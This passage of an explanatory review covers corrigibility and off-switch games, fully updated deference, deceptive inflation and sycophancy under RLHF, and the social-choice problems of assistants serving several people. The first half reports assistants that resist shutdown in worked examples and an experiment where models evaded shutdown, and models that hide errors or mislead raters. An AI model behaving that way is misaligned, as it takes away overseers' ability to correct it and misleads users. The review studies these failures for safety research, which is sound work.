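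### Repeated rounds and costly questions

Deference can break down even if the assistant has the right payoff formula. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff.

In the first example, the game lasts 100 rounds. Action A is worth −1 and action B is worth 1. The assistant proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the assistant would obey, because shutting down is worth 0, which is better than −1. But here 99 rounds remain and obeying would give up a payoff of 99, so the assistant does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes B in the next.

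Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If B is good, she tells the assistant to wait, so an order to shut down means the assistant has nothing useful left to do.

The repair depends on her not confusing the two answers. Suppose the assistant thinks B is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. After she orders it to shut down, there is still a 10% chance that B is good. The assistant could ask about B eleven more times without acting and go by the majority of her answers, which would almost certainly be right if her mistakes were independent. That would leave 88 rounds, so disobeying would be worth about 0.1 × 88 = 8.8, compared with 0 for shutting down. If enough rounds remain, even a small chance that she made a mistake gives the assistant a reason to keep running.

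People are more likely to make mistakes about long plans than about single steps, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking the human only about small, simple actions. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* objects that small actions can be harder to judge, since nobody can tell what a message will do from the individual bits sent over the internet.

Small steps also require many questions if the assistant asks about each one. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions, each with a 99% chance of being worth 3 and a 1% chance of being worth −3, and the human always judges them correctly. Asking about an action avoids an expected loss of 0.03. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the best assistant asks none, and on average one of its 100 actions is harmful.

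Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their assistants disobey, they usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to do what the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree. But their assistants assume that the human knows the payoff, and their formula can represent what the human tells them. Carey's faulty assistant, by contrast, does what the human has rejected.

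### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object more generally to relying on uncertainty. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an assistant that defers because humans know something it doesn't would do even better to find out what they know and then stop deferring.

Suppose an assistant considers three payoff functions equally likely and believes that people know which is right. It would get a payoff of 10 by optimising the right one and 0 by optimising a wrong one. If it shut down, people would get 6 on their own. Shutting down is then better than guessing, which is worth 3.3 on average. But if the assistant could learn the answer by watching people, at a loss of 1 for the delay, staying on would be worth 9. It should then resist being shut down while it is still uncertain, because it expects to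 learn the answer.

If one of the three functions is right, people should want the assistant to stay on too, since 9 is more than 6. The assistant is dangerous if all three are wrong, because it will still resist shutdown just as firmly, learn which of the three fits people's behaviour best, and optimise that one.

Making some of the assistant's uncertainty permanent wouldn't solve the problem, because an assistant that can't learn anything more maximises the average payoff under its remaining beliefs, as the paperclip robot did earlier. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed goal. An assistant that thinks human behaviour reveals nothing about the right payoff also has little reason to expect people to do better without it.

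In an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell's main reply is that an assistant should start with a broad prior and act cautiously while it learns. It could become certain of a very bad payoff only if its designers had given every alternative a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answers that even without certainty, the assistant will stop learning once it no longer expects useful evidence, and that it can foresee this from the start.

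The tea drinker example supports part of each side's argument. Adding one hypothesis with a prior of 1% was enough to correct the machine, as Russell would expect. Without that hypothesis, the machine followed Bayes' rule throughout and still became almost certain of something false. Designers can list the alternatives when the choice is between two coffees, but Carey argues that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable for everything people care about, so designers will have to use approximations that may leave out the truth.

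Russell also says the prior doesn't have to include exactly the right payoff. If the closest function in it would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without help. That is true by definition if the 0.1% measures lost payoff. But designers see only the formula, and a nearly correct formula can lead to a much larger loss. In the example with logarithms, leaving out one attribute removed all limits on the harm, and would have even if 99 other attributes had been correct.

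His third reply uses the off-switch game. If an assistant wants to keep observing and there is any chance of harm in doing so, it should announce its plan and let people stop it. This works if their decision is the best evidence available. Suppose the decaf machine is 60% sure and the owner makes mistakes 20% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 1.2, but if the machine could disable the switch, watch her for a week and then judge correctly 95% of the time, that would be worth 1.65. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness.

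Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Gleave similarly explains that full updating may be harmless if the assistant has learned people's preferences perfectly, but brings back Carey's problem if it hasn't. Russell's replies therefore show that uncertainty can protect people while the assistant's model is approximately right, but not that it protects them from an error in the model itself.

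Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions a different step. An assistant may care about people's preferences directly, including their preference that it stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. In the decaf example, suppose the owner loses 0.3 whenever the machine acts without letting her decide. A machine that is 99% sure will then wait if she errs less than 11% of the time, up from 1%. Even a machine with no uncertainty will wait if she errs less than 10% of the time. This answers the objection as long as the payoff formula includes her wish to decide, because the machine can't learn that wish if the designers left it out.

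Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which 13 language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from misunderstanding what the user wanted, which clearer information could correct. The experiment doesn't test fully updated deference, because nothing suggests these models were calculating a belief about θ.

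Other researchers make obedience an explicit priority instead of deriving it from the assistant's uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and completing its task. Deference ranks above the task, so no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions absolute priority. Such an assistant can learn everything about its user's preferences and still obey. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems perform much worse, so whether these solutions are worthwhile depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown in dangerous ways.

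### Rewarding what looks good

So far the assistant has been trying to infer a hidden payoff. RLHF instead trains it to earn people's approval as a substitute for the payoff. Approval and the payoff can differ whenever the person rating the work can't see all of it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their human compares pieces of work according to what she believes happened, based on incomplete observations. An assistant trained on her comparisons learns to maximise the payoff she believes she is getting:

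believed payoff = true payoff + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a policy with a higher believed payoff than the truly best policy but a lower true payoff. Compared with the best policy, she must overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect *deceptive inflation* if the assistant makes its work look better than it is, and the second *overjustification* if the assistant gives up some real value to prove that its work is good. They show that a policy that is best by her ratings, but not truly best, must involve at least one of these two behaviors.

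For example, suppose an assistant installs software successfully half the time, and a successful installation is worth 1. If it shows all error messages, the user rates it correctly, at 0.5 on average. If it hides them, it can't use them to fix problems, so only 40% of installations work. But the user sees a clean log every time, assumes a 90% chance of success, and rates it at 0.9. Averaged over all installations, she overrates the failures by 0.54 and underrates the successes by 0.04, which accounts for the difference between her rating of 0.9 and the true value of 0.4. Training on her ratings therefore favours the assistant that hides errors. An example of overjustification would be an assistant that fills the screen with detailed logs the user has to read, just to prove that a simple installation worked.

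Modelling what the user could see can help the designers. If they know that she would see a clean log either way, they can treat her rating of 0.9 as a guess. Lang and colleagues find that this modelling is sometimes enough to recover the true payoff, but in other cases several payoffs fit her ratings equally well and lead to different behaviour.

Experiments with people show a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

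OpenAI saw this in a product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

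*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so more ratings from the same people would have reinforced the problem.

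In an assistance game, the assistant treats a rating as evidence about the payoff, not as the payoff itself. If people approve of flattering advice 90% of the time whether or not it helps them, a thumbs-up should not change the assistant's belief about whether the advice helps, so the assistant has no reason to flatter anyone. But this works only if the assistant's model of people includes their weakness for flattery. Suppose the assistant instead assumes that people approve of helpful advice 90% of the time and unhelpful advice only 10% of the time. If it starts with a 50% belief that the advice helps, one thumbs-up will raise that belief to 90%, and a second will raise it to almost 99%.

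## When the assistant serves several people

An assistant that knows exactly what everybody wants still can't satisfy two people who want different things. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer different coffee beans but share a machine that holds only one kind at a time. The machine can't maximise both their payoffs, so it has to maximise some combination of the two, such as their sum. The sum is neither Ana's payoff nor Ben's, so the three players no longer share one payoff. To Ana, the machine looks much like the biased one from two sections ago, except that the bias now comes from Ben's interests instead of a bean seller's, and she may therefore gain by misleading it.

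### A gain of 0.6 and a gain of 1

Ana gains 0.6 from dark beans (option X) and nothing from light beans (option Y). Ben gains 1 from light beans and nothing from dark ones. The machine asks each of them to report how much they care, using any number up to 10. It treats the reports as true and picks the option with the higher total.

| What they report | Beans | Ana gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
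| Both tell the truth | Light | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana claims 1.5, Ben tells the truth | Dark | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both claim 10 | Coin toss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Ana gains 0.6 by exaggerating, but Ben loses 1, so the pair loses 0.4. Ben can exaggerate too. Once both claim 10, neither gains by claiming less, and the machine learns nothing from their reports.

When someone's report changes the outcome, a standard remedy in economics is to charge them what the others lose as a result. If Ana misreported, she would gain 0.6 but pay 1, so she would tell the truth. But most assistants can't charge their users this way, and *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting when training maximises their summed welfare.

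### Gibbard's theorem

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people, each with a private payoff function. The assistant maximises a welfare function of all the payoffs, usually their sum. In the paper's main version, the people first act for themselves while the assistant watches, and then the assistant acts for everyone.

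An assistance game with several people is related to a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A voting rule is *straightforward* if every voter has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a rule without chance can be straightforward only if one voter dictates the result or only two results are possible. In 1978 he extended the theorem to rules that use chance, showing that a straightforward one must be a random mixture of rules with two possible results and rules in which one person chooses alone from a menu. If people show the assistant what they want through demonstrations, and care little about the demonstrations themselves, each demonstration is in effect a vote, so the theorem applies to the assistant too.

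The coffee example has only two options, so a simple vote would give nobody a reason to lie. But a vote would count a gain of 0.6 the same as a gain of 1. The machine was open to manipulation because it took the strength of preferences into account.

A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows how easily someone can manipulate a common type of learning algorithm. The algorithm looks for behaviour whose features match the average of all the demonstrations. Suppose Ana wants coffee of strength 0.5, while Ben wants 0.3 and demonstrates it honestly. If Ana demonstrates 0.5, the machine settles on 0.4. If she demonstrates 0.7, it settles on 0.5, which is what she wants. The paper gives an efficient method for finding the best misleading demonstration in larger problems, so designers can't rely on computational difficulty to prevent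 manipulation.

### When people's own actions count

Demonstrations in real life often have consequences of their own. If Ana has to drink the coffee she demonstrates, asking for 0.7 is less attractive. Fickinger and colleagues write her objective as

w × (payoff from her own action) + (payoff from the assistant's action)

where w is the weight of her own action. They call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of the reward through what they do themselves.

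Suppose each person and the assistant act once, all payoffs are whole numbers between 0 and M, and people's own actions count w times as much as the assistant's. Choosing anything but her favourite lowers Ana's payoff from her own action by at least w, and she can gain at most M through the assistant. If w is greater than M, she should choose honestly, however the assistant uses her choice. If payoffs needn't be whole numbers, w must exceed M/g, where g is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best payoffs. In the coffee bean example, M is 1 and g is 0.6, so people's own actions would have to count at least 1.67 times as much as the assistant's.

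A smaller weight still helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's payoffs adding up to 1. A voter can gain by abandoning her favourite only if the other two votes are split between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. If her payoffs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she gains by lying, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. But if she also receives the payoff of the option she votes for, honesty is worth about 0.83 (0.5 + 0.33) and lying 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4). Over all possible payoffs, this change cuts the share of voters who could ever gain by lying from a third to a ninth.

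Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. In the same paper, Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have hurt the people who made them.

#### The bandit apprentice game

The earlier paper calculates how many demonstrations are needed to keep people honest in a *bandit apprentice* game. Several people and an assistant face a row of slot machine arms. Each arm always pays a given person the same amount, but it may pay different people different amounts. People know their own payoffs, but the assistant sees only which arms they pull. In each round, the assistant either lets someone pull an arm or pulls one itself.

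Suppose each person gets T turns, and then the assistant pulls the arm that most people chose most often. To mislead it, someone has to pull a worse arm in at least half of her turns. If her favourite is worth less than C and beats the runner-up by more than ε, this loses her more than εT/2, while the assistant's single pull can gain her at most C. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that being honest is best for her if T is greater than 2C/ε. With C = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, this condition requires more than 12 turns per person.

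That is a lot of work for one action by the assistant. By the same reasoning, if the assistant pulled its arm 100 times, each person would need more than 1,200 turns. The condition gets harder to meet as the assistant does more, and people mostly want assistants that do a lot.

Honest choices also show the assistant only each person's favourite arm. Suppose three arms give Ana rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and give Ben 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them would choose it. An assistant that picks one of their favourites gets a total of 0.6 every time. With one perfectly rational person, a single pull is enough to find the best arm, but with several people the loss can continue for as long as the game lasts.

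#### A mechanism that reveals rankings

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism that gives people a reason to show their whole ranking. Each person chooses one of M arms in each of M rounds. The assistant carries out the choice only if that person hasn't chosen the arm before. Since people would rather have good payoffs sooner, they choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An arm gets 1 point each time someone chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third.

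At the end of each round, the assistant has a small chance of stopping and picking an arm at random. These chances add up to one half over the whole game. Otherwise, it picks an arm with probability proportional to the arm's points.

In the example with Ana and Ben, the middle arm gets 1 point and the others get 4/3 each. The assistant picks the middle arm about 30% of the time, for an average total of 0.66. This is only slightly better than 0.6, because rankings don't show how much people like their second choice. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the best possible total is at most √(M log M) times what the mechanism achieves, up to a constant factor.

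### Raters who want to influence a model

Companies that train language models with RLHF collect comparisons from many raters and usually pool them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under ideal conditions the resulting reward model ranks answers as a *Borda count* would, by how often people prefer each answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

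Raters can manipulate a Borda count. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A wins by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend A is the worst answer, B wins by 7 to 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that companies should treat data collection as a mechanism design problem, where the rules have to work even if participants try to exploit them.

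Newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two such methods aren't *strategyproof*, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting. With one of them, a single rater can ruin the result for everyone by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

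Preventing manipulation can make the overall outcome worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem and related results to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, or 10% with ten raters.

An algorithm that uses the median can do better, given an extra assumption. Suppose three people want coffee of strength 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A machine that uses the average makes coffee of strength 0.57, and the third person can raise this to 0.6 by asking for 1. A machine that uses the median makes it 0.5, and she can't raise that whatever she asks for. The algorithm takes the median separately for each feature of an answer. Raters can still gain a little from errors in the estimates, but the gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. With enough raters and comparisons, the result approaches the best total.

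This assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. The assumption fails if, for example, raters care about both brevity and thoroughness, because a more thorough answer is usually longer.

#### Picking a rater at random

Another strategyproof method, known as random dictatorship, is to choose a rater at random for each question and answer as she would. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single model can match random dictatorship's average effect on everyone's welfare, or come arbitrarily close to it. For Ana and Ben, the method is a coin toss. Neither can gain by lying, but their average total is 0.8, which is 0.2 less than they would get from light beans.

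If no payoff is negative, random dictatorship with equal chances achieves on average at least 1/k of the best total, because each of the k people gets her favourite at least 1/k of the time. This matches the limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues found. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure gains over a random choice between two answers, and by that measure the loss has no limit. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite.

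They found no such pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In each, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which option was better but differed in how much it mattered to them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof if raters never make mistakes and the model will face the same mix of questions as in training. This is consistent with the Borda example because their model chooses between two answers at a time and favours each as often as the raters did, whereas the model in the Borda example always gives the answer with the highest score.

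Some researchers try only to limit manipulation. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for example, bounds how much a group can gain by misreporting. All these results concern what raters could gain by lying, not how many actually lie.

### One assistant for each person

Ana and Ben could each have their own assistant. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person delegates to one assistant and the assistants deal with one another. It distinguishes failures of *control*, where an assistant doesn't do what its own person wants, from failures of *cooperation*, where the assistants work badly together. Either can result from poor alignment, meaning that the players want different things, or from a lack of capability.

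In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car that has it to itself and 0 if both take it. Both cars take the motorway, for a total of 6. If one took the beach road, the total would rise to 8, but that car's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, each car serves its passenger perfectly and the only failure is one of cooperation. If a passenger would have preferred the sea view, there is also a control failure.

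Sourbut and colleagues derived a bound on how much the people lose from these failures. They also simulated small random games, in which people did better as each kind of alignment and capability improved. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in small games.

Even perfectly aligned assistants that cooperate perfectly may not achieve the highest total payoff for the people they serve. Suppose Ana's assistant doubles all her payoffs, so that it counts her gain from dark beans as 1.2 instead of 0.6. This changes none of her choices, so the assistant is still perfectly aligned with her. But if the two assistants maximise the sum of their own payoffs, they will choose dark beans. The outcome is efficient, in that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, but the people's total is 0.6 instead of 1. To avoid this, the assistants need to measure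 both people's payoffs on the same scale.

### How to weigh one person against another

An assistant can't learn that scale from behaviour, even when everyone is honest, because it can mistake careful choices for strong preferences, as with the café orders. If β is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, an assistant that assumes 1 for both will infer a gain of 1.2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and buy dark beans.

Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison from each rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of preferences in the population. The designer still has to decide how to combine these preferences, and the main proposals for doing so can give different results. In this example, Ana and Ben choose among three plans for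 their machine.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Ben's coffee | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Some of each | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Equal payoffs | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Utilitarians maximise the sum of payoffs, so they choose the first plan. Their best-known argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual payoffs, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

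Egalitarians who care most about the worst-off person choose the third plan. *Nash welfare*, the product of the payoffs, is highest for the second, because it rewards a high total but penalises inequality. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising the sum with a guaranteed minimum for everyone. A minimum of 3 would again select the second plan. They show that this kind of guarantee has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the chatbot data, the guarantees lowered average welfare mainly because accommodating a few raters' preferences made everyone else worse off.

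The sum and the minimum both depend on the units used for each person's payoffs. If Ana's payoffs were all ten times larger, the third plan would have the highest sum and the first would have the highest minimum, so the utilitarian and the egalitarian would swap plans. The second plan would still have the highest product, but the product depends on what counts as zero for each person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues also settle how to compare people's payoffs by assumption, taking each person's payoffs to add up to 1. In the first example, this would make Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 1 count equally.

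Voting and random dictatorship ignore how strongly people hold their preferences, so they don't need to compare that strength between people. Personalised assistants avoid having to choose between people's preferences when each person can have a separate outcome, such as their own chatbot's tone, but not when people share a machine or a road. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may reinforce people's existing views.

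Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets the weights and minimums has power over everyone the assistant serves. Companies that use RLHF already exercise this power when they choose their raters, because a group with more raters gets more weight. The paper leaves open the governance question of who should make these choices.
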